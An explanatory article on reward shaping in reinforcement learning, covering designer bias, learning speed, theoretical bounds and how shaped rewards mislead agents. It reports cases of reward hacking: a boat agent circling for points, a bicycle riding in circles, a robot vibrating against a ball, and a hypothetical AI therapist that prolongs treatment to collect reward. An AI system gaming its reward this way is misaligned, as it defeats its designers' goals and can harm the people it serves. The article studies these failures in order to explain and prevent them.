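# Reward shaping and training on the final objective alone: faster learning against the designer's bias

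## Final objectives, shaping rewards and what "unbiased" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. A human designer decides what earns reward. In a game, the designer can reward only winning, or can also give smaller rewards along the way for things that ought to help, such as picking up a weapon. Researchers call this reward shaping. Shaping often makes learning much faster, and on some tasks a program rewarded only for the final result learns almost nothing. But the added rewards depend on the designer's beliefs about how to play well, and if those beliefs are mistaken, the program can learn the same mistakes.

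### A shooting game

One example is a shooting game for two players on a small map with walls. Each player has a gun and forty rounds. The game ends when one player hits the other, or in a draw when time runs out. A program called the agent plays one side. Everything outside its control, including the opponent, is its environment.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe learning as an exchange between an agent and its environment in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. In the shooting game, the state holds the positions of both players, the direction each one faces, the rounds left and the time on the clock. The actions are moving, turning and firing. The agent chooses among them using its policy, which gives the probability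 of each action in every state.

One complete game is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) set γ to 0.99 when training an agent to fight the built-in opponents in the shooter Doom. At this setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and a reward five hundred steps away for less than 0.01. Discounting therefore changes what counts as good play, because a quick win scores higher than a slow one whether or not the designer cares about speed. The examples below use γ = 1 to avoid this complication.

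The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. If a win gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the value of a state is the probability of winning from there. A state in which the agent has the opponent in its sights might have a value of 0.8, or 0.3 if the agent's gun is empty. V* denotes the value under the best possible policy. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many learning algorithms use this relation, the Bellman equation, to propagate the value of a win back to the states that led to it.

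An untrained agent has to win by chance before it can learn from a win. This is the problem of exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. Lample and Chaplot used a common approach. Their agent began by acting entirely at random, and over the first million steps they lowered the share of random actions to one in ten, where it stayed. After a win, the agent still has to work out which of several hundred earlier actions caused it, a problem called credit assignment. This was especially difficult in their version of Doom, where a kill required finding an enemy, aiming, and then waiting for a slow rocket to arrive.

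### The final objective and what designers add to it

The final objective is the measure of success the designer cares about, written as a reward R. In the shooting game, R is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A shaping reward F is an extra reward the designer adds to guide learning. The agent then trains on the shaped reward, R + F. In Doom, the score was kills minus suicides. Lample and Chaplot added a positive reward for picking up health packs, weapons and ammunition, and negative rewards for losing health and for shooting or losing ammunition.

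They did so because the score alone is a sparse reward, one that is zero at almost every step. A dense reward gives information at most steps. Dense rewards are often also shaped, meaning that they contain something besides the objective, but density refers only to how often a reward carries information.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox illustrates the difference between a final objective and a shaping reward with a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal cell as fast as possible. If the agent receives −1 on every step until it arrives, the reward is fully dense but contains no advice. The return is the negative of the travel time, so maximising it minimises the travel time. If the agent instead receives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, the return counts the steps towards the goal. The agent can then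 collect reward without limit by repeatedly stepping away and coming back, whereas reaching the goal would stop the rewards.

Knox gives a further variant that is more instructive because nothing visibly goes wrong. The agent receives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. The best policy under this reward does take the agent straight to the goal. But to write the reward, the designer had to know which steps lead there. Knox asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer misread the map. The reward of −1 per step still works in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the designer knowing the route.

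A sparse reward can also fail to capture the objective. In an exercise in Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Every escape earns the same return, however long it takes, so a robot that wanders about and eventually gets out already earns the maximum. If the designer wanted a fast escape, the reward should have depended on how long the robot took.

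### Hints and costs

Suppose the designer of the shooting game penalizes the agent 0.01 for every shot that hits nothing. Whether this is shaping depends on why the designer added the penalty.

A term that discourages wasting ammunition may be a hint or a cost. If the designer cares only about winning, and thinks that an agent which saves its ammunition will win more often, the term is a hint and belongs in the shaping reward F. If the rounds are real and somebody has to pay for them, a win with five wasted rounds is better than a win with thirty. The term is then a cost and belongs in the final objective R, even though its formula is the same.

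The difference matters when the policy that wins more games also wastes more rounds. Suppose policy A wins 60% of its games and wastes thirty rounds in each, while policy B wins 50% and wastes five. With the fine, A has an expected return of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and B has 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. An agent that trains well on this reward ends up closer to B. If rounds cost money at that rate, B is the right answer. If the fine was only a hint, the designer has given up one game in ten to save ammunition that nobody needed. Only a hint can rest on a false belief about what leads to winning (a shot at a wall, for instance, might scare an opponent off). A cost can be set too high or too low, but then the mistake is about what the designer wants.

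A designer can often tell whether a penalty is a hint or part of the final objective by comparing two games with the same result. If the game with fewer shots is no better in itself, the penalty for shooting is a hint. The ammunition penalty in Doom was a hint by this test, since the score counted only kills and suicides. The penalty for jerky motion that Sutton and Barto suggest for a robot arm is part of the objective, because the designer in their example also wants smooth movement.

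The line between the final objective and shaping is harder to draw outside games. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list fuel consumption and vehicle wear among the things that make a drive better or worse, alongside collisions and progress to the destination. They class rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, or for not changing lanes, as shaping, because these are rules of thumb that a car may have good reason to break, for example to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. But they concede that the boundary is not always clear when nobody has written down the true objective, as is the case for driving. A reward for keeping a distance from other cars could be a hint about avoiding crashes, or it could stand for something passengers value for its own sake. The designer has to decide which, and readers can't see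 that decision in the reward function unless the designer keeps R and F separate.

### What "unbiased" means here

Training on R alone is unbiased in the sense that the agent maximises only the stated objective, without the designer's opinions about how to reach it. Designer bias is how much worse the agent does on the final objective because the shaped reward favours different behaviour from R. If A is the best policy for R, B is the best policy for R + F, and the fine was only a hint, the designer bias is 0.10, the difference between their chances of winning.

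Statisticians use the word differently, calling an estimator unbiased if it is right on average over many samples. Knox and colleagues use it that way when they note that the mean score of sampled episodes is an unbiased estimator of a policy's expected score. Someone could play ten thousand games with policy B, average the shaped returns, and get an accurate, statistically unbiased estimate of 0.45, but it would estimate the wrong quantity. A usage in machine learning is closer to designer bias. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues describe bias in supervised learning as the error that comes from wrong assumptions, as opposed to limited data. Designer bias is similar in that more training does not remove it, and just brings the agent closer to the best policy for the reward it was given.

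"Unbiased" also does not mean that the objective is a good one. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner whose designer measures success by the amount of dirt it picks up. The machine can maximise this measure by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. Earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is now known as reward hacking. Training on this measure would be unbiased in the sense used here, because the example has no shaping reward, but the measure itself is wrong. Russell and Norvig suggest instead awarding a point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. The penalty would not be a shaping reward, because electricity use and noise are real drawbacks rather than hints about how to clean.

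An unbiased reward does not guarantee a good agent, because training may stop far short of the best policy for the reward in use. This gap is the learning shortfall. Suppose the designer can run a million training games, and that after a million games on R alone the agent wins 20% of the time, while the best policy wins 60%. The shortfall is 0.40. A designer who could get policy B from the same number of games would be right to prefer it, despite the bias. Some shaping adds no bias. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of F, potential-based shaping, that leaves the best policies unchanged.

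### From animal training to the textbook rule

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, dates the first hand-shaping to 1943, when Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball with its beak. The term first appeared in print in 1951, in an article where Skinner explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a line on the wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once this happens often, the trainer picks a higher line, so the easy early rewards disappear as the dog improves. Sutton and Barto use "shaping" in this original sense, for a reward that starts out easy to get and gradually moves towards the one the designer intends. By contrast, an F that a programmer adds to R often stays in place for the whole of training, even after the agent no longer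 needs it.

The textbooks advise fairly firmly against permanent additions of that kind. Sutton and Barto write that the designer uses the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved." In their chess example, a program should receive reward for winning and not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. They would put knowledge about pieces and the centre in the agent's initial policy or initial value function, where it gives learning a starting point without redefining success. Russell and Norvig give nearly the same advice about performance measures in general, which is to design them around what one wants to see in the environment, and not around "how one thinks the agent should behave". Knox and colleagues summarise both as "specify how to measure outcomes,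 not how to achieve them", and ask for careful justification of any exceptions.

Some of the best evidence for exceptions is in Sutton and Barto's own later chapter on designing rewards. They acknowledge that an agent with a sparse reward may wander aimlessly for long periods. They also report computational experiments in which agents with limited time, information or computing power got closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. They compare this to how animals choose food. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most of what they eat, so they go by taste, which works well enough in surroundings like those in which it evolved.

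## How intermediate rewards make learning faster

A sparse reward makes both exploration and credit assignment hard. Shaping can help the agent reach its first success and learn which actions led to success, though it often helps with only one of the two.

### A lock with twenty choices

In a simple example, an agent must choose correctly between left and right 20 times in a row to open a lock. After a wrong choice, it has to start again. It earns a reward of 1 for opening the lock and 0 for everything else. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, so it needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average to earn its first reward. Until then, every attempt earns 0, whether it fails at the first choice or the last.

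If the designer adds a small reward for each correct choice, the agent can repeat the choices that were rewarded and guess the next one. If a guess earns no reward, the agent makes the other choice on the next attempt, so each failed attempt settles at least one more choice. The agent knows the whole sequence after at most 20 failures and opens the lock by the 21st attempt. Because about half its guesses are right, it needs only 11 attempts on average.

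The same problem arises well beyond this example. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a theoretical monograph, shows that the amount of experience needed for uniformly random exploration can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Researchers still test new algorithms on locks. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses two locks, with rewards of 0.25 and 1, so an agent may settle for the smaller reward before it has ever opened the better lock.

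Shaping helps partly by making up for random guessing, which is a poor way to explore. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a similar task, in which an agent has to move right at every one of N steps to reach a chest on the sea floor. Random play takes 2ᴺ episodes on average, which for N = 50 is over a quadrillion. An agent that moves right wherever it has learned how, and tries an unknown action elsewhere, reaches the chest within N episodes, even though it gets no reward along the way and receives a small penalty for each step to the right. The same strategy would open the twenty-choice lock in at most 21 attempts, if the agent can recognise a dead end when it reaches one. But this strategy is specific to the example, and efficient general versions are hard to build for large problems.

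Cleverer exploration doesn't help either if the agent can't recognise dead ends because each wrong choice leads to more doors that look just as promising as the right ones. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that when only one sequence of L actions earns a reward, with A actions available at each step, any algorithm may need about Aᴸ/2 attempts for an even chance of finding it. For the lock, that is 524,288 attempts. In this version, intermediate rewards are the agent's only evidence of progress.

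### Which action made the difference

In the shooting game, suppose that waiting behind a doorway raises the agent's chance of winning from 30% to 35%. The agent already wins regularly, so exploration isn't the problem, but each game ends in 0 or 1, and the result also depends on hundreds of other actions and on the opponent. The agent would need roughly 700 games with the doorway and 700 without to detect the five-percentage-point gap at two standard errors. If it received a reward of 0.05 as soon as it took up position, and judged the action by that reward, it would need only one try.

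*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows how delayed rewards hurt both standard ways of estimating value. Monte Carlo methods average complete returns, so their estimates include noise from everything that happens after the action. In one test task, the agent chooses between two branches of a tree, then moves through it at random, accumulating rewards that it receives only at the end. Large rewards unrelated to the choice can hide the difference between the branches. Temporal-difference methods use the Bellman equation, which passes information about a late reward back one state at a time. The number of updates needed to correct the early estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

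Shaping speeds up learning by giving the agent useful feedback soon after it acts. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, uses the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the only reward is a penalty for crashing, all other positions look alike to the agent until the effect of the penalty has propagated back to them. With a shaping reward based on the pole's angle, the agent quickly gets evidence that tipping over is bad. In the ideal case, the designer knows the optimal value function V* and adds the change in V* to the reward at each step. The expected shaped reward is then 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action, so the agent has to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, but an approximation can provide part of the benefit.

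How much shaping speeds up learning depends on the learning method. Rewards for changes in value cancel out over an episode, except for a constant, so they don't reduce the noise for a method that compares actions by their complete returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a task in which learning with such shaping is still slow. The agent makes 20 moves, of which only the first two matter. The right pair gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. With the shaping rewards they tried, the 150 still came at the end of the episode, and learning took far longer than with their own method, which moves the reward itself to the actions that caused it.

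*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calculates the separate effects of exploration and credit assignment on learning time in a chain of states whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. With the final reward alone, the expected learning time is at least 2^n₁ − 1. Adding a shaping reward that the agent learns from its own successes gives it the best policy straight after the first success, but it still has to reach that success by chance, so the learning time stays exponential. An exploration bonus without the shaping reduces the time to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and the two together reduce it to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 10, the learning time is over a million with the final reward alone, 640 with the bonus, and at most 32 with both the bonus and shaping.

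### Ruling out parts of the map

Even a good general-purpose exploration strategy has to visit every state at least once in the worst case, because the reward could be anywhere. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, ask how much of this search a designer's rough knowledge can save. They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with the best policy. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ at the value of each state under the best policy, and the main assumption is that the guess is nowhere too low:

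V*(s) ≤ β · Ṽ(s) for every state s

Here β is a number of at least 1. With β = 1.5, the true value may exceed the guess by up to half.

They build the guess into UCBVI, an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. In the modified version the bonus is larger for actions that lead to promising states, and the estimated value of a state can never rise above βṼ. Suppose a corridor leads to a part of a maze where βṼ is 0.6, while the agent could get 0.8 by going the other way. After enough visits the agent stops entering the corridor, and all the states that it could reach only through the corridor drop out of the search. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that grows only slowly, their main result is

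Regret after N episodes ≲ L · βṼ_max · √(S_left · A · N)

where L is the number of steps in an episode, A the number of actions, Ṽ_max the highest value in the guess, and S_left the number of states the guess cannot rule out. Without shaping, the bound has L² in place of L · βṼ_max, and the total number of states in place of S_left.

Good shaping shrinks the part of the environment the agent has to explore and limits how optimistic the agent has to be about unfamiliar states. If the guess rules out three quarters of the states, that alone halves the bound. Suppose a win earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an episode has 100 steps, β is 1.5, and the highest guess is 1. The factor in front then falls from 10,000 to 150. These are upper bounds, so actual savings can differ.

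Their simulations show the same pattern. In one maze, the agent starts between two corridors, only one of which leads to the goal. Shaping helped a lot there because it ruled out the other corridor. It helped much less in a maze with a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in the guess made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning. However, the guesses were the true V* multiplied by random factors, so the simulations test how much error the algorithm tolerates, not whether a human designer could produce a guess that good.

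The shaping in this theorem also differs from the usual R + F because it scales an exploration bonus that fades with experience. As long as the assumption holds, the agent still approaches the best policy for R. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that most applications, including large projects such as OpenAI Five (which learned the video game Dota 2), use hand-built rewards that may be biased.

### How far ahead the agent has to search

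Many practical algorithms explore by acting partly at random. In the worst case this takes exponentially long, yet it often works. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call the effective horizon, which they define through a simple algorithm. To choose its first action, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions and follows each one with random play until the end of the episode. It does this m times per sequence and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and repeats the procedure for the next step. The total experience it needs is

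L² · Aᵏ · m = L² · Aᴴ steps, with H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon H is the smallest such value at which the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time. The experience the algorithm needs therefore grows exponentially with H, which can be much smaller than the length of the episode. H is small when random play scores visibly better from a good position than from a bad one.

When the lock gives a reward only at the end, random play after a correct first choice succeeds once in 2¹⁹ tries. H is about 20, so the algorithm needs some 400 million steps. If each correct choice earns 1, trying each option once is enough to find the correct one, because the wrong one never earns anything. H falls to 1 and the total falls to 400 × 2 = 800 steps, or 40 attempts.

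Giving all these rewards together at the end leaves H unchanged. The agent in the lock benefits from credit for partial success, but for this algorithm the timing of that credit does not matter, partly because the lock involves no randomness. Where later events are noisy, as in the shooting game, delaying the reward makes it harder to tell what a single action contributed.

To test the theory, they calculated the effective horizon for 155 environments based on common benchmarks and trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each. The resulting bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. In 104 of the environments, taking the action that scored best under random play was optimal. PPO found the best policy in 80 of those, but in only 15 of the other 51.

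The evidence on shaping itself is weaker. A test on 77 shaped versions of 33 grid tasks compared the change in training time that the theory predicted with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. This is better than bounds that ignore the reward function, which cannot predict any change. For DQN, however, an older measure that counts only rewards within a fixed number of steps reached 0.70. The theory also covers only deterministic environments with a fixed list of actions, and it does not account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), addresses environments that involve chance.

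### Rewards for every step or one total

More recent theory compares an agent that sees the reward for each step with one that sees only the total at the end. The step rewards in this work are true parts of the objective, so they introduce no designer bias. Any difference between the two agents therefore comes from the extra information.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns from totals alone in about

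C · L³ / ε² episodes

where ε is the learning shortfall the designer will accept. The formula leaves out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the functions the agent has to learn. C, the coverability, is small if one fixed spread of experience can cover whatever any policy might do. In the lock it is at most 4, because at every step the agent is either on track or in a dead end, with two actions in each case. If every wrong choice opens up new places, C can grow exponentially with the number of steps. So learning from the total alone is often affordable, given an algorithm that explores deliberately.

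Learning from total rewards alone is sometimes impractical. Chen and colleagues construct a task in which it takes a number of episodes exponential in d, the number of parameters in the reward function. With step rewards, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. The task has only two steps, and the agent knows from the start how its actions change the state, so neither a long delay nor hidden parts of the environment can explain the gap. The difficulty is working out from the total what each step contributed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that seeing only totals carries no inherent statistical disadvantage, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well.

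*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the saving from step rewards at a factor of order n/ln n for a task of n steps, or about 7 for n = 20, ignoring constants. If a share η of the step labels is wrong, the factor shrinks by (1 − 2η)², so 10% errors remove about a third of the advantage. The paper derives this for training a program to check reasoning, then applies it to reinforcement learning in general, which seems too broad. In the lock, step rewards cut the average number of attempts by a factor of about 95,000 for an agent that explores at random, but not at all for one that recognises dead ends and explores deliberately.

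### When shaping adds little

Shaping helps little when the agent can easily succeed by chance. A lock with five binary choices takes 32 random attempts on average, and step rewards reduce that to at most 6. In a fast simulator, the difference hardly justifies the risk of a badly chosen reward.

A good starting policy has a similar effect. If the agent begins with a policy that makes each choice in the twenty-choice lock correctly 90% of the time, it opens the lock in about one attempt out of eight, often enough to learn from the final reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found this with a small language model tracing a path through a star-shaped network. On an easy version, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training, it learned the task with every method they tried, including rewarding only the correct answer.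 One method that gave credit to individual steps needed fewer rounds of training, but such methods made each round roughly five times slower.

On a harder version, which the model never solved, all the methods failed, including some that were supposed to provide dense rewards. Those methods score a step by checking whether attempts that continue from it succeed more often than before. No attempt succeeded, so every step scored 0. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), which reports faster learning with no loss in final performance, likewise rewards the agent for visiting states that led to success in the past. Such rewards can help only after the agent has succeeded at least once. A hand-written reward, like the one in the lock, does not have this limitation.

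Shaping also fails if the signal does not separate good actions from bad ones. One way to score a step is to let a stronger helper model finish the task from there. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) points out that a strong helper may succeed even after a pointless step, which then earns a high score. It recommends rewarding the change in the chance of success instead. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this on the hard task with helpers that solved it about 65% and 85% of the time. The helpers produced non-zero scores for half or more of the steps, but the model still never learned the task and often ended up repeating the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers' approach was too different from the model's own.

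Even an ideal shaping reward sometimes brings no clear gain. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests PPO on a trading game whose best policy is known exactly, with a shaping reward calculated from the optimal value function, V*. In five pairs of training runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three of the pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The original game already gave a reward at every step, and shaping made the rewards about 75% more variable from step to step.

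## How a shaping reward turns the agent away from the final objective

A shaping reward gives the agent a bonus or penalty for certain behaviour, which the agent weighs against its chance of winning. If the designer sets the bonus or penalty badly, the agent may avoid something useful, or keep repeating what the designer meant only as a step towards winning.

### The fine for firing at a wall

Suppose the opponent in the shooting game backs away when bullets strike the wall next to it. If the agent fires 20 rounds at the wall before crossing an open space, it drives the opponent out of a good position and raises its chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.60. The designer has not thought of this tactic and still penalizes the agent 0.01 for every shot that misses.

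If the agent misses no other shots, its expected return is 0.50 without the tactic and 0.60 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.40 with it. The wall shots raise its chance of winning by 0.10 but incur 0.20 in penalties. The better the agent learns from the shaped reward, the more reliably it avoids these shots, so it wins 50% of its games when it could win 60%.

A tactic that raises the chance of winning by Δp through n missed shots increases the expected shaped reward only if the fine per shot is below Δp/n. Here the limit is 0.10/20 = 0.005, so the agent uses the tactic at a fine of 0.004 but not at 0.006. A fine of 0.01 makes a missed shot worthwhile only if it adds at least one percentage point to the chance of winning. A designer who chose 0.01 because it looked small next to 1 probably didn't intend that.

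The fine can also suppress part of a tactic. If the first five shots at the wall add 0.06 to the chance of winning and the other fifteen add 0.04, the agent fires five and stops. It then wins 56% of its games instead of 60%, so the designer bias is 0.04.

Discounting makes the problem worse, because the penalties come before the win. Suppose γ is 0.99, the agent fires one round per step, and a win comes 200 steps after the first shot. The extra 0.10 chance of winning is worth only about 0.013 when the agent starts firing, so the penalty per round would have to be below roughly 0.0007 for the tactic to raise the agent's expected return.

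The wall shots are hypothetical, but designers do use such penalties. Lample and Chaplot gave their Doom agent a negative reward for shooting, along with the rewards for health and items described earlier. They do not report that opponents retreat from gunfire, so nothing suggests that the penalty kept their agent from using this tactic.

Another set of Lample and Chaplot's shaping rewards may have lowered the agent's score. They trained a separate network, on a map without enemies, to steer the agent whenever it saw no enemy or had run out of ammunition. They rewarded this network for picking up items, penalized it for walking on lava, and added a small reward for distance travelled, which made it explore faster and stopped it from turning in circles. These rewards reflect an assumption that roaming and collecting are better than waiting for enemies to come. The game's score is kills minus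 suicides. On a small map that the agent knew from training, it scored 152 in 15 minutes without this network (167 kills, 15 suicides) and 128 with it (138 kills, 10 suicides).

Lample and Chaplot nevertheless counted this as an improvement, because they judged agents by kills per death, which rose from 4.64 to 5.52. On unfamiliar maps the network improved both measures. The comparison also involves an extra network, so it can't show how much of the lower score came from the shaping rewards.

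### When a step replaces the goal

A designer can reward a useful step so generously that the agent never moves on from it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

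Retellings of the bicycle story vary, and in some the bicycle circles the goal. Parr describes a version in which the designer adds a reward for balancing. The agent can collect that reward for as long as it stays upright, so if turning towards the goal risks a fall, it may collect more reward by riding in circles.

Lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduce the problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. An ordinary move has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 for each ordinary move to the right. Moving right and then left now gives 2 − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat these two moves until their total reward exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal. With discounting, the result depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever has a return of about 50, so the agent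 still heads for the goal. At γ = 0.999, which gives more weight to future rewards, the return is about 500, and the agent never reaches the goal.

In a similar story, a designer wanted a soccer robot to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball. The robot stood next to the ball and vibrated, touching it over and over. If a touch earns a hundredth of the reward for a goal, and the robot touches the ball ten times a second, vibrating for ten seconds earns as much as a goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits the story to Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper. The retellings give few details, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

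*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a scoring scheme that largely avoids this problem. Andre and Teller evolved a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines the programs that score best. Their scheme gave credit for approaching the ball, kicking it and keeping it out of the team's own half, but it capped each item. Approaching the ball counted for at most about a thousandth of a point and kicking it for a hundredth, while a win counted for 20 points more than a draw. Each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Once a team could score goals, the small credits hardly mattered, and the programs could develop what Andre and Teller call an "unbiased solution".

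Their team finished in the middle of the field at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer tournament. It drew with a much stronger side by using an offside trap. Nobody had programmed the trap, which evolved in practice games against the previous year's champions.

The cap on each shaping reward matters as much as the reward's size. With no limit on the number of kicks, a hundredth of a point per kick would eventually have outweighed a win. In the shooting game, a reward of 0.01 for picking up a weapon does little harm if the agent can pick up only one per game, but it can do great harm if the agent can repeatedly drop the weapon and pick it up again.

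OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with no added shaping reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

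The makers of CoastRunners presumably placed the targets to draw players along the route, which works for people who also want to win the race. A designer who uses an existing score as the final objective R may therefore be including someone else's shaping reward in it.

### Confusing reward with value

These cases share a mistake that Van Roy (2025) calls conflating reward and value (*Reward Learning*, Stanford lecture notes). The difference is easy to see in chess, where a queen has great value because it helps to win the game, but having one earns no reward.

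In the earlier shooting game example, a state in which the agent has the opponent in its sights had a value of 0.8. Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 0.8 for every step it spends in that state. Two steps of aiming then earn 1.6, which is more than the reward for winning, and a successful shot ends the game, so the agent can earn no more rewards for aiming. The best policy is to keep the opponent in its sights and never fire. The ideal shaping reward from the previous section also uses V*, but it rewards the change in V* from one step to the next, so holding a good position earns nothing.

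Few designers would make a mistake this large. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a much smaller one can be enough. Their example has three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0, where the agent spends most of its time;
- a means, with a reward of −1, which the agent has to pass through;
- an end, with a large reward M.

At each step, the agent can move or stay. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the means state. From there it can stay or move to the end state, which sends it back to the common state. Marklund and colleagues measure success by the average reward per step over an unlimited time.

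With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99. That is an average of 0.97 per step, the best possible result. If the designer, knowing that the agent has to pass through the means, gives that state a reward of 5 instead of −1, a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, whereas staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent trained on this reward stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst any policy can get.

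The shaping reward was only a twentieth of the reward for the final objective, yet it turned the agent away from that objective. Any shaping reward above 0.99 would have done the same.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation as the number β in

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

where r is the true reward and r̂ is the reward used in training. Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it makes no difference. (In this setting V* measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another.) With the numbers above, the means has a value 97 points higher than the common state, almost as high as the end itself, because the end is only one step away. As a result, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to trap the agent. Their theorem is more general. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed positive number, the best policy for r̂ gets stuck at the means once M is large enough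 and ε small enough.

Two features make an environment vulnerable to a shaping reward that turns the agent away from the final objective. Some states have a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and others have a high value but a low reward and the agent can visit them as often as it likes. The shooting game has both features, because a win ends the game but the agent can aim for hundreds of steps. If the agent can collect the reward for a useful step only once per game, the second feature is missing, and the worst outcome is an unnecessary detour.

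The same mistake can arise when nobody writes a shaping reward. In a common method, people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. Marklund and colleagues discuss an agent trained this way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To complete a level, the player has to climb a ladder and get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. People presumably preferred clips in which the agent got closer to the key, and the method treated these preferences as evidence that the top of the ladder was rewarding in itself. Completing the level would have ended the game, but the agent could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

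Marklund and colleagues prove that the reward this method infers is just the optimal value function V* plus a constant if each clip shows a single step, both clips start from the same state, and people judge by the value of the state the agent ends up in. With longer clips, the inferred reward is a mixture of reward and value, which can still trap the agent. Inferring how good each action is compared with the best one, instead of how good each state is, avoids the problem in theory. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents trained on an approximate version of this measure did poorly.

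One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. If the training reward gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the program gets the most reward by asking for one short success after another and never finishing the treatment.

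The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in many realistic environments, but acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice.

### A best policy that the agent never finds

In the cases so far, the shaped reward has a different best policy from R. A penalty can also do harm without changing the best policy, by leading the agent to avoid a behavior before learning to do it well.

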